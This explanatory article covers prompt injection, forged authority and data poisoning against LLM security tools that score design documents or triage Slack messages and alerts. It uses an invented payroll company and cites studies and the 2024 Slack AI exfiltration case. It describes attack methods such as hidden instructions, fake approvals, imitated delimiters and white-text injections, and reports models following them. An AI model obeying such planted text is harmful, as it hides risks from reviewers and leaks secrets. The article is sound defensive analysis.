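# Prompt injection and data poisoning in LLM security tools that read chat messages and design documents

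## Security tools that read chat messages and design documents

Companies use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help their security teams decide what needs attention. A model may read the design document for a new product and rate the product's risk, sort alerts from monitoring software, or respond to an employee who asks for database access in a chat channel. Two kinds of tool are common, and some products combine them. A **risk rater** is an LLM that reads material about a project, alert or request and returns a risk score or label. A **triage bot** is an LLM tool that sorts incoming messages or alerts and routes, closes or escalates them.

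Both depend on text that the security team did not write. Engineers write the design documents, employees of every department post in Slack (a workplace chat service), and an alert can contain a file name or an email subject line that an outsider chose. **Untrusted text** is any text the tool reads that someone outside the security team could have written or altered. Most of it is honest, but whoever writes it has some influence over the tool's verdict. If that verdict decides whether a human looks at a project, a person who wants to hide something or meet a launch date has a reason to use that influence.

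### From sorting messages to making decisions

In an early public example, OpenAI (2024) released the code of three Slack bots that its security team uses with its models. *OpenAI's Security Bots, Slack's IMDSv1 ➡️ 2 Journey, the Kubenomicon*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, credits the bots to Fotis Chantzis, Tiffany Citra and Harold Nguyen and describes each in one line. The SDLC (software development life cycle) Slackbot decides whether a project merits a security review. The Triage Slackbot sends requests that arrive in a Slack channel to the right sub-team. The Incident Response Slackbot chats with people who have been part of an incident alert.

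Matthew Knight, OpenAI's head of security, described similar uses at a conference that spring, according to Pluralsight's *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity* (2024). A model routed employees' questions. A chatbot asked employees whether an unsafe configuration was intentional, so that the engineer who later opened the ticket already had the answer. Another model sorted the public's reports of possible bugs into those worth a look and those out of scope. Knight said of the routing tool that "in the worst case scenario, the message still goes to an engineer". A bot that decides a project needs no review lacks that safeguard, because the engineer who might have noticed the mistake never sees the project.

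Companies have since let models make more of the decisions. In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that models triage almost all of the company's initial security alerts before humans are involved. He added that OpenAI increasingly connects these detections to limited automatic responses, while people remain responsible for the decisions with the highest impact. He advises other companies to automate in stages, starting with a model that only makes recommendations.

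TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, uses an agent (an LLM that can call other software) to examine every alert in its security channel before a person does. The agent closes 17% of these alerts by itself, according to *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026). It also resolves 45% of IT help requests without anyone opening a ticket, approves a short list of low-risk infrastructure changes, and handles about 10,000 interactions a month in total.

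Levi reports in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that the company's alert-triage agent agreed with human analysts roughly 95% of the time in Salesforce's tests on past cases. Salesforce receives several hundred alerts a day. At 300 a day, 5% disagreement would mean 15 alerts, although the agent leaves low-confidence cases to people. Agreement on past cases is also weak evidence of how the agent handles text written to mislead it, unless those cases included some.

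Some security teams also use LLMs to review designs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a web application that compares a project's design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It later connected the application to an internal index of policies, past decisions and related systems. Once the security team trusted the risk assessments, it let teams approve their own projects whenever Claude rated the launch as low enough in risk, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. At Asana, which makes project-management software, an AI reviewer reads an intake form and then a design document, draws on past reviews and known bugs, and sorts risks into those to fix before launch, those to fix soon after, and those that would be nice to fix. A security engineer still makes the final decision on every feature,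 according to Johnson (2026) in *Asana catches security risks before anyone writes a line of code*.

All of these accounts come from the companies that built the tools. They show that several AI and software firms run such tools in production, but not how common the tools are in banks or hospitals.

### Slack's investigation agents

The most detailed public description of such a system comes from Slack's security team. The first version, in May 2025, was little more than a 300-word prompt (the text a program sends to a model) with a role, a list of data sources, a method, a report format and a set of labels to choose from. Its results varied widely. The model sometimes cross-referenced evidence well and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence helped only somewhat, and Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes prompts as "just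 guidelines".

The team therefore split the work into a chain of separate model calls, each with one purpose and a structured output (a fixed format with named fields). A Director agent poses questions. Four Expert agents, covering access, cloud infrastructure, code and threat intelligence, search their own data sources and return findings. A Critic agent checks the findings against the evidence the Experts cite, gives each finding a credibility score, and assembles the most credible ones into a timeline. The Director reads the timeline and decides whether to ask more questions or conclude. In one investigation, an Expert judged that a credential (a password or key) was handled securely, but the Critic found that it was exposed, and the Director turned the investigation to that problem.

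Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* reports that, of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 10.4% "speculative" and another 15.4% "misguided", meaning they had no evidence or misread it. That is about 44,000 weak findings from ordinary work. Slack built the Critic to counter hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods, and the timeline step drops findings that do not fit the rest of the evidence. A planted log entry or code comment is harder to catch because the Expert that reports it will have a real source to cite.

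### One design document, from upload to score

The rest of the discussion uses the example of Dunmore, an invented company that sells payroll software. Its project bot, a risk rater, scores every new project from 0 to 100. Projects that score 50 or above go to a human reviewer, and the bot waives review for the rest. Dunmore also has a triage bot in a Slack channel where employees request access to systems. The triage bot reads each request and the thread around it, grants requests that look routine, and forwards the rest to a human approver.

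Suppose a team at Dunmore wants to send payroll records to an outside analytics vendor every night. An engineer uploads the design document, and the project bot first collects its text, which can include more than the visible paragraphs. SecArchBot, a design-review bot from the online broker Deriv, accepts architecture diagrams and extracts their words with optical character recognition or a vision model, as code samples in Deriv's *SecArchBot* show. The model therefore receives a label inside a picture as text, like the rest of the document.

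Next, the bot retrieves related material from the company's records, much as Anthropic's and Asana's tools do, because the design document alone rarely shows how risky a project is. For the payroll export, it might find Dunmore's data-sharing policy, which the security team wrote; a Slack thread in which two engineers discuss the plan; and an earlier review of the same vendor, parts of which a reviewer probably copied from another team's document.

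The bot then combines trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. In Deriv's code, a single function takes the system's name, the service details, previous security reports and the user's input, and returns one block of text that begins by telling the model to act as a senior security architect. A later step inserts the user's text again, along with parts of the model's first answer, into another prompt for the service that draws the recommended architecture. The prompt for Dunmore's bot likewise contains the scoring instructions, the policy, the old review, the Slack thread and the design document, one after the other.

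The model returns a score and a short list of reasons. A structured output can guarantee that the score is a whole number between 0 and 100, but not that it is right, and Slack warns that structured outputs remain open to "cheating and hallucination". Scores also change without any attack. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that when the company used agents to rate software vulnerabilities against a severity scale, the early labels were too broad and changed with the agents' instructions. The team responded by versioning the scale and the prompts and recording the priorities that human reviewers expected.

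Ordinary code then compares the model's number with 50 and either opens a review ticket or posts a waiver. Security teams used such cut-offs before LLMs. GitLab's *Security Review Framework*, for example, uses yes-or-no questions to choose which teams to involve, and each team then scores the feature on dimensions such as its access to sensitive data to decide how deep the review should go. With an LLM, the number now depends on free text.

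The cut-off also determines how much influence an attacker needs, since the attacker only has to get the score below it to avoid review. If the payroll export would score 68 without manipulation, the attacker has to lower its score by 19 points, to 49. A project that would score 52 needs a drop of only 3 points, which may be no more than the model's own variation from one run to the next. When a score is too high, a reviewer loses an hour but finds the mistake. No reviewer opens the document when the score is too low, so the mistake may surface only when something goes wrong.

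### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Most software keeps instructions separate from data, so a payroll program doesn't run an employee's surname as code. LLM applications blur this separation because the operator's commands and untrusted documents both reach the model as natural language in the same context window, the text a model takes in at once. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies the lack of a boundary between instructions and data as the weakness behind attacks that arrive through documents.

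Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they pass all their input through the same attention mechanism, which interprets each token (a word or piece of a word) in relation to the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and passive data. Models learn the difference only indirectly, in training, from a passage's position, the formatting around it, and what instructions usually look like. This makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

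Developers mark the parts of a prompt by putting the document between delimiters, adding a warning that its contents are only data, or using the role tags that chat models provide to separate the operator's text from the user's. The survey calls these measures useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested whether role tags control which role a model attributes to a passage. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary text in the tags of different roles and used them to train probes, small classifiers that estimate the attributed role from the model's internal state. Because only the tags changed, the probes could learn to identify roles without relying on writing style. When the researchers applied the probes to injected text, the style of the writing determined the role the model perceived, across four model architectures,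 three ways of tagging and every layer of the models. If the tags had kept roles securely separate, the signal for the false role would have fallen to zero. For Dunmore, this means that the model may give a paragraph in the design document some of the weight it gives the security team's scoring instructions if the paragraph reads like them, even though it sits inside the section marked as a document.

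### Prompt injection, false evidence and data poisoning

**Prompt injection** is text placed in a model's input to make the model do something its operator did not ask for. It is indirect when the text arrives through content such as a message or a document, as it usually does with the tools described here. At Dunmore, an engineer could add a passage to the design document, unrelated to payroll data or vendors, with instructions for the project bot to give a low score. If this works, it is because the model treats part of the document as a command.

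**False evidence** is an untrue statement about the thing being judged, which misleads the model without instructing it. For example, the engineer might write that the nightly export contains only anonymous totals when it contains names and salaries. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the injected passage but not this statement, because the bot has to use the document's contents to produce a score. The statement could also mislead a human reviewer who had only the document. It may have been true when it was written, since design documents go out of date.

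**Data poisoning** means corrupting data that the tool stores or learns from, which affects its later decisions on other cases. Someone at Dunmore could edit a knowledge base page to list payroll exports as a low-risk category. Any later project whose review retrieves that page may then get a lower score, even if its team is honest and has never seen the edit. Real tools keep such stores and add to them as they work. Asana's reviewer gains context from each completed review. The agent at TRM Labs notes gaps in the company's documentation while it handles alerts and requests, then drafts new guidance from those notes. Jessurun and Franklin say a person must approve this guidance before the agent can use it.

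The categories overlap because a poisoned page can hold either a hidden instruction or a false statement. "Poisoning" then describes where the text is stored and how many later decisions it can affect. The categories still need different defences. Dunmore could look for injected instructions in the text, but would have to check the claim about anonymous totals against the export, and would need a record of who changed the altered page and when.

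## Who can write to the tool, and what its output can do

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what damage they could do. For a tool that reads other people's text, building one mostly means tracing that text from where it is written to the decision it affects. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT with source-and-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A **source** is a place where an attacker can supply text. A **sink** is an output or action that does harm if the attacker steers it. An attacker needs both, so defenders can stop an attack at either point.

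OpenAI puts much of its effort into the sinks because malicious text has become harder to recognise. Early injections were direct commands on web pages, which newer models are less likely to obey. Attackers now write messages that resemble social engineering. In a 2025 example from outside researchers, an email about a company restructuring claimed that the reader's AI assistant already had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters for malicious text usually miss such messages because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

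OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer caps refunds in software, and lying can't raise the cap. The comparison only partly fits Dunmore's project bot. An email assistant can do its job without being able to send data to strangers, but a risk rater has to let the design document affect the score, so Dunmore can't cut the path from the source (the document) to the sink (the score). It can limit who writes the text, how far the text moves the score, and what happens automatically when the score is low.

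### Listing the sources

Dunmore's security team starts by listing every call in the bots' code that fetches text. For each call, the team asks who can write to the source and what the platform guarantees about the writer's identity.

Slack gives apps a fairly good record of ordinary messages. Each message comes with the author's user ID, the channel and a timestamp, according to Slack's *message event*. After an edit, the app also gets the editor's ID and the time of the edit, but the original text is no longer available. Someone could post a harmless message, wait for colleagues to reply with their approval, and then edit the message before the bot reads the thread. According to Salesforce, Slack's owner, any full member of a workspace can join any public channel, so a bot that searches public channels takes in text from the whole company.

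The display name beside a message is much weaker evidence of who sent it than the user ID. Slack's *The one about usernames* (2017) explains that display names are not unique and that people can change them, and it advises developers to rely on IDs. If Dunmore's code pastes a thread into the prompt as a transcript of names and messages, an engineer who takes the security chief's display name can write messages that appear to carry the chief's authority.

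Contractors and clients may have guest accounts. Workspace owners and admins control which public channels a guest can use, but Slack lets ordinary members add some guests to further private channels, so a private channel can gain guests without an admin's involvement. Slack Connect channels are shared with other companies. Up to 250 organisations can join one channel, and an app there receives messages and files from all of them. The channel can be private at one company and public at another, so a channel that Dunmore treats as private may be open to every employee of its partner. Slack tells developers to identify external users from two fields, a flag for strangers and the ID of the user's home workspace, because no single field marks a user as external.

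Apps can also post in Slack, and one extra permission lets an app use a chosen name and photo, making the message appear to come from a person, according to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*. Slack tells developers to do this only with that person's permission, but a malicious developer can ignore the rule. The bot ID is a more reliable clue because, according to Slack's *bot_message message*, it identifies the sending app even when the displayed name differs. Slack warns that any member can install an app unless the company requires approval. Even a genuine bot ID doesn't establish who wrote the words, since alerts can contain outsiders' text.

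Outsiders may also be able to post to a channel by email. According to Slack, by default any member can get an email address for a channel, and anyone with the address can post there.

Employees also bring other people's text into the tool. When an engineer quotes a thread, uploads a PDF or pastes in a vendor's answers to a security questionnaire, Slack can identify the engineer but not the original author. An employee can also do this unintentionally by posting a link. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* describes how Slack fetches the linked page and displays some of its metadata as a preview. The bot may receive that text, written by the page's owner, as part of the employee's message.

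Comments on design documents can be even harder to trace. Google lets people open a file to anyone with the link, as commenters or editors, and visitors who haven't signed in appear as "anonymous animals". People with accounts can change their names, although Google says their email addresses remain visible in the sharing menu. If the project bot reads comments along with the document, some of that text may come from people nobody at Dunmore can identify.

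### Listing the sinks

For each output, the team asks what happens next and whether a person would notice a mistake. A lowered score can mean that a review is skipped, and a closed alert can leave an intruder in the system. Dunmore's triage bot doesn't close alerts yet, but the team includes that output because the company plans to add it. A misrouted request usually wastes time, though it could also reach an approver who knows too little about the system to refuse it. Access takes effect as soon as it is granted, so an attacker can use it before anyone checks the log.

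Both bots post replies in Slack, and a reply can leak data through a link whose address includes confidential text. Clicking the link sends that text to the site's owner. Chat apps that show previews can send it without a click because they fetch the address themselves, as PromptArmor, an AI security company, has demonstrated. This risk is easy to overlook because neither bot has the job of sending anything outside the company. Slack recommends turning off previews for messages that may contain links written by a model, and blocking links to domains that the company hasn't approved.

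OpenAI offers a similar limit in ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional setting that restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. Ordinary software enforces this restriction, so it holds whatever the model has read. But Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes the company's warning that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". Dunmore's project bot responds with a score, so blocking outside connections wouldn't protect the review decision.

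### The table for Dunmore

The team then matches each source with the sinks it can reach, including the planned alert function.

| Source | Who can write there | What the platform establishes | Sinks in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public channels | Every full member, and guests whom admins add | User IDs of the author and last editor | Lowered score, leaked data |
| Guests and shared channels | Contractors, clients, partner companies' staff | User ID and home workspace | Granted access, misrouted request, leaked data |
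| Automated posts | The app's developer, and anyone whose text the app passes on | Bot ID, but not the original author | Closed alert, misrouted request |
| Emails to a channel | Anyone with the address | Not necessarily any Slack user | Misrouted request, granted access |
| Display names | The account holder, or an app with the extra permission | Nothing by themselves | Granted access, lowered score |
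| Quoted threads | Whoever pastes the quotation | User ID of the person who pasted it | Lowered score, granted access |
| Link previews | The owner of the linked page | User ID of the person who posted the link | Lowered score, granted access, leaked data |
| Uploaded files | The uploader and any earlier author | The uploader's identity | Lowered score, leaked data |
| Document comments | Anyone with the link, if the settings allow it | An account, or nothing for visitors who haven't signed in | Lowered score |
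| Text pasted from vendors | The vendor, and the employee who pastes it | User ID of the employee | Lowered score |

The most urgent rows combine an outside writer with an action that no person checks. For example, if an employee links to a stranger's web page in an access request, the link preview can supply text from that page to the bot that grants access. The bot has little need for previews, so Dunmore can remove them from its input. Dunmore can also keep partner companies out of the access channel and stop the channel from accepting email. According to Slack's *Manage incoming emails for your workspace or organisation*, owners and admins can switch off incoming email on the two most expensive plans and can restrict who creates the email addresses on any paid plan.

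The project bot's main source, the design document, has no such fix, and the person who wrote it usually wants the project to go ahead.

### The Slack AI case of 2024

A vulnerability in Slack's own AI assistant shows how a harmless-looking source can reach an unexpected sink. Slack AI answered employees' questions by searching their company's messages. It followed Slack's access rules, so it could use only messages the employee was allowed to see, including those in every public channel in the workspace, even channels the employee had never joined.

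PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes two demonstrations. In the first, the victim had stored an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who could not read that channel, created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted one message there. In it, the attacker instructed the model to answer a question about the key by displaying a false error notice with a link, and to put the key in the link's address.

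When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both the private message and the attacker's message. The model received them in the same context window and followed the attacker's instruction. If the victim clicked the link to log in again, the key went to the attacker's server, without the attacker needing to know it or speak to the victim.

The victim also had little chance of tracing the attack. Slack AI cited the private message as its source but not the attacker's message, which also did not appear on the first page of search results. In the second demonstration, the victim asked for a summary of a manager's messages and received a phishing link, which leads to a site that tricks people into giving up information, for example with a fake login page. This time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were unreliable. A company should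 therefore keep its own record of the text the model received, so that it can investigate a suspicious score. The model's list of reasons may leave out the passage that influenced the score.

PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14, 2024. Slack asked for more information over the next two days, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members' ability to search public channels was "intended behavior". Simon Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took this reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. The search did respect Slack's permissions, but permissions control which text a person may read. The harm here came from letting text that anyone could write influence an answer that also contained a secret.

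PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". Slack said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but did not explain in the statement what the patch changed.

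Attackers needed an account, which limited who could attack, but a change to the product may have opened the way to outsiders. By the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI had begun to read uploaded files. An outsider could put instructions in a PDF, perhaps as hidden text, and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor considered this attack highly likely to work but had finished its tests before the change. Salesforce did not answer SC Media's question about the file risk, according to *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Slack says its current protections include measures against prompt injection, filtering of web addresses and checks on the format of answers.

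Dunmore's project bot works much as Slack AI did, searching the company's messages for anything relevant to a project. An employee could post in a forgotten public channel and wait for the bot to retrieve the message during a review. The message could then lower a score without further action from anyone, whereas the attacker in the Slack AI case needed someone to click before they could collect the secret.

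### Who would do it

An outsider has the fewest ways to get text to the tool. Vendor documents, linked pages, email addresses and alerts can all carry an outsider's text, but the outsider usually can't see the score and so can't tell whether an attempt worked. Some attacks need to work only once, however, such as getting an alert about an intrusion closed. A guest or a partner's employee can see the channels they belong to and learn from the bot's replies there. Their activity can also be traced to their accounts, and Dunmore can see who invited a guest and can remove the account.

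An outsider with a stolen account can pose as an employee. In 2024 a hacker obtained a Disney employee's logins through malware on the employee's personal computer and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of the company's Slack channels, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Intruders also used stolen credentials to enter the Slack system of Nikkei, a Japanese media company, and may have exposed the names, email addresses and chat histories of more than 17,300 people, according to The Record's *Japanese media giant Nikkei reports Slack breach exposing employee and partner records*. Neither source mentions an attempt to manipulate an AI tool. But an intruder with an employee's login can usually post as that employee, and the platform will record the message under the employee's user ID. Old threads would also show the intruder which requests the bot approves.

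A malicious insider has similar access and understands the company better. The insider may know which systems matter, which reviewers are strict and how teams usually describe their projects. But the user ID correctly identifies the insider, who can lose their job or face prosecution.

The most common attacker is probably a project owner who only wants to skip a review, although no source has data on this. A review can delay a launch, and the owner controls the bot's most important input, the design document. If the owner can see the score and resubmit, each attempt shows them what the bot responds to. Most project owners would never plant a command for a model, but many might call a dataset "limited" or leave out an awkward connection to another system. They may not consider this an attack, and if asked, they can call it an oversight.

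### Whether a company needs to worry about its own employees

In *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations* (2025), Tim Kellogg argued that prompt injection is not a concern for LLM reviews during development, because the threat model there "generally doesn't include employees intentionally trying to harm the company". He mainly criticized applications that generate database code while they run and ask an LLM whether the code is safe. He argued that this check gives no security because an attacker who can influence the code can also influence the check. He recommended fixed limits, such as a read-only database account.

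The exception is reasonable for the tools that many programmers use. If a model comments on an engineer's code and the engineer decides what to do, an engineer who tricks the model gains almost nothing, because the usual human review still takes place. Kellogg also advises readers to build a threat model for each application. Following that advice leads to a different conclusion for Dunmore, where the model's verdict can replace the human review.

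His premise about employees also covers too few people. Development tools read text from vendors, partners and strangers. For example, Cline, an AI coding tool, ran a triage bot that read issues anyone on GitHub could file. The Disney and Nikkei breaches show that someone else may be using an employee's account. And the project owner who describes a risky export as routine in order to launch on Friday doesn't intend to harm the company.

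Kellogg's claim that a competent attacker will always defeat an LLM check is too strong if it means every attempt succeeds. The attack in OpenAI's email example worked half the time. But an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt at Dunmore had a 50% chance of success and the attempts were independent, four submissions would give a 94% chance of at least one waiver. An LLM check can still save money when most people are honest, so the company needs to know how many dishonest submissions it can tolerate.

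### How much manipulation a waiver can bear

Suppose that a human review costs Dunmore $2,000 and that a serious flaw costs $400,000 if nobody finds it before launch. These are assumed figures, and the calculation also assumes that a human reviewer would find the flaw. Each waiver saves $2,000 but carries some chance, *p*, of a serious miss. The waiver pays on average only while

*p* × $400,000 < $2,000, or *p* < 0.5%.

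If the bot misses a serious flaw in 0.2% of the projects it waives, Dunmore has an expected loss of $800 and an expected net saving of $1,200 per waiver. Over 1,000 waivers, the company can expect two serious misses and a net saving of $1.2 million.

Suppose some of those 1,000 waivers go to projects whose owners manipulated the bot to hide a serious flaw, and the rest have the ordinary miss rate.

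| Manipulated projects per 1,000 waivers | Expected serious misses | Miss rate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.20% | $1,200,000 saved |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.50% | About $2,000 saved |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.60% | About $397,000 lost |
| 10 | 12.0 | 1.20% | About $2,792,000 lost |

Three manipulated projects cancel nearly all of the saving from the waivers, and a fourth turns it into a net loss. A test on 1,000 honest projects could measure the 0.2% accurately and still miss this, because people who manipulate the bot are more likely than others to have something to hide.

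Not every manipulated project will contain a serious flaw. If a share *m* of the waived projects involve manipulation, and a share *q* of those have a serious flaw, the overall miss rate is

(1 − *m*) × 0.2% + *m* × *q*.

With *q* at 10%, Dunmore could tolerate at most 30 manipulated projects in 1,000. Thirty-one owners who only want to save time would therefore do about as much expected damage as three people who are each hiding a serious flaw. A company where many teams face launch dates may be more likely to have the 31 than the three.

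Dunmore would struggle to detect the change from its own losses. If it waives 200 projects a year, the ordinary rate of 0.2% produces an average of 0.4 serious misses a year, and one successful attempt to hide a serious flaw raises that year's expected rate to 0.7%. The chance of a year without a serious miss is about 67% at the ordinary rate and still about 37% at the break-even rate of 0.5%. Such a year is therefore weak evidence that the waivers are safe, especially as some flaws take longer than a year to surface.

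The result also depends heavily on what a project could expose. If a flaw in the nightly payroll export would cost $4 million instead of $400,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.05%. Even without an attacker, the bot's ordinary miss rate of 0.2% would then cost Dunmore an expected $8,000 for every $2,000 review it skipped. On those figures, a human should review the payroll export whatever score the model gives it.

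## How instructions and forged authority in text lower a risk score

The simplest attack on a risk rater is to put an instruction in the document to return a low score. It works when the model treats the instruction as if it came from its operator. This is also the attack developers know best. They have trained models to resist it for years, and many models now give a document about the same score with or without the instruction.

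**Forged authority** is text that falsely claims to come from someone entitled to decide, such as the security team. At Dunmore, an engineer might add a comment to the design document that makes it look as if a security reviewer has already cleared the payroll export. Developers can't simply train a model to ignore such comments, because real reviewers leave approvals in comments and Slack threads, and a useful bot should sometimes take them into account. A forged approval can use the same words as a real one and differ only in who wrote it.

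An attacker can also imitate the tool's own structure by writing text that resembles the delimiters around the document, or text that looks like the end of the document followed by a finished assessment. An LLM continues the text in front of it, so if that text already seems to contain a verdict, the most likely continuation may be one that agrees with it.

Both kinds of imitation work because models tend to infer who is speaking from style more than from role tags. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the text's position or a plain statement about who is speaking can mislead a model in the same way.

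### A test on security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured these attacks on a tool that sorts security logs. Many log fields record text that an intruder typed, such as an attempted username or a requested web address. A single request can carry both an intrusion attempt and a message to the model that will judge it. The intruder needs no account because the company's logging system delivers the message.

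The researchers generated 200 artificial logs for each test condition: 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to run commands on a server, and 80 were harmless. They added a short text to one field of each malicious log, then had gpt-4o-mini, a small and older OpenAI model, label the log, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of text: direct orders, forged authority, imitated structure and orders that looked like encoded data. They tested each combination of text and job under four defences, for a total of 48 conditions.

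The bare prompt gave the model a one-line description of its role and the fields in one run of text. A second version put labels around each field and warned that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the labels; one added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the other added a fixed set of permitted outputs. An attack counted as successful if the model classified a malicious log as benign, wrote a summary that agreed with the injected text or omitted the attack, or recommended doing nothing.

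| Job and added text | Bare prompt | Labelled fields | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling: direct order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labelling: forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling: imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct order | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
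| Recommendation: direct order | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation: forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders never led the model to label a malicious log benign, though they did spoil some summaries and recommendations. Orders that looked like encoded data failed in every condition. With those orders attached, the model labelled none of the malicious logs benign, so the logs were not too hard for it to classify. The false claim of authority was therefore what caused the model, when given the bare prompt, to label 82 of 120 malicious logs benign.

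Labels around the fields cut that rate from 68% to 15%, a drop well beyond the margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Restricting the model to fixed outputs, which teams often do for safety, brought the rate back up to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang point out that an output restriction takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. They suggest that with fewer answers to choose from, the model's tendency to accept the claim leads it to classify more cases as benign, but they did not test this separately. Dunmore's rule that the score must be a whole number from 0 to 100 is the same kind of restriction.

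Averaged over all texts and jobs, attack success fell from 26.6% with the bare prompt to 11.8% with fixed outputs, the lowest of the four. But half of the texts were orders that seldom worked under any defence. For forged authority and imitated structure alone, average success fell from about half to just under a quarter, and the phrase filter did as well as fixed outputs. An attacker will also choose the text that works best, which makes fixed outputs a worse choice than labelled fields alone for labelling, despite their lower average. The best attack on that job succeeded 33% of the time against fixed outputs and 17% against labelled fields.

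### Summaries that leave out the attack

Imitated structure spoiled 96% of summaries under the bare prompt, but the researchers counted none that explicitly called the log benign. The paper's one sample summary does call its log benign, which appears to conflict with that count. Labelling a log only requires choosing among a few words, while summarizing it requires deciding which facts matter, how strongly to state them and whether anyone needs to act. When the log seemed to contain a finished assessment, the model left out the attack, described it more mildly or concluded that no action was necessary.

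A monitor that searches for false "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these failures. The failures matter for any tool that works in stages. If Dunmore had one model shorten long design documents and another score the shortened version, an attack on the first model could make it leave out the payroll data. The second model would then correctly score what it received, and its list of reasons would look sensible.

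Fixed outputs, which make the model choose among prepared summaries, reduced the rate to 38%. In those cases, the model chose a summary that leaned towards benign.

The study tested one model, and its percentages don't carry over to others. The researchers showed this themselves with a simple simulator of an LLM analyst, based on earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time at labelling under the bare prompt, but the real rate was zero. The logs were artificial, and real ones contain cut-off fields and odd formatting that could help or hinder an attacker. The attack texts were also fixed in advance, so the results don't cover an attacker who revises them after each attempt.

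### Hidden text in scientific papers

A scientific paper is more like a design document than a log entry is, because it is long, its authors want approval, and the reviewer must weigh several qualities at once. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as paper reviewers against 15 kinds of hidden text. They put the text in tiny white type on the last page, where a person would overlook it but software that extracts words from a PDF would not. The models scored each paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, such as novelty and technical soundness, and a total of 21 or more out of 35 meant acceptance.

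Eight open models, which anyone can download, reviewed 200 documents, including accepted and rejected conference papers and blank templates. Some failed badly. Either of the two most effective texts raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by about 85 percentage points and its average score by almost 14 points out of 35. The same proportional shift on Dunmore's scale would be 40 points, enough to lower the payroll export's score from 68 to 28.

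Five commercial models each reviewed 50 papers, a sample so small that one paper changes a model's acceptance rate by 2 percentage points. None of the 15 texts changed GPT-5's acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result, with one kind of text raising its acceptance rate by 13 points, or about six papers.

Scores can change even when the acceptance rate doesn't. GPT-5 Mini's rate also stayed the same, but one text raised the average score it gave by 1.84 points out of 35. That is about 5 points on a scale of 100, which is enough to get a project that scores 52 past review but not enough for the payroll export.

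Among the open models, size was a poor predictor of resistance to the attack texts. Most of the texts had little or no effect on Qwen 3, which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, was among the most vulnerable. But one text raised the share of papers Qwen 3 accepted by 37.5 percentage points, so a test of only a few attacks could have missed this weakness.

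Appeals to authority often backfired. A false claim that a workshop had unanimously endorsed the paper lowered the average score by about 1 point with GPT-5 and 4 points with Falcon 3. But a false expert endorsement raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 55 percentage points. These results may differ from the log study's partly because of whose authority the attacker forged. A triage bot has reason to follow the security staff who run it, while a paper reviewer has no duty to agree with a workshop. No one has tested this explanation by giving the same model both kinds of claim. If it is right, a fake note from Dunmore's security chief should be a greater risk to the company than fake praise from a consultant.

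### What counts as a successful attack on a judge

Researchers call a model that scores or ranks text an "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) selected 45 of 863 works for review. Fewer than 45 concern attacks on the judges themselves, because some of the studies use judges as defences or measuring tools. The reviewers searched for the term "LLM-as-a-judge", so they may have missed work on tools that go by other names, such as alert triage.

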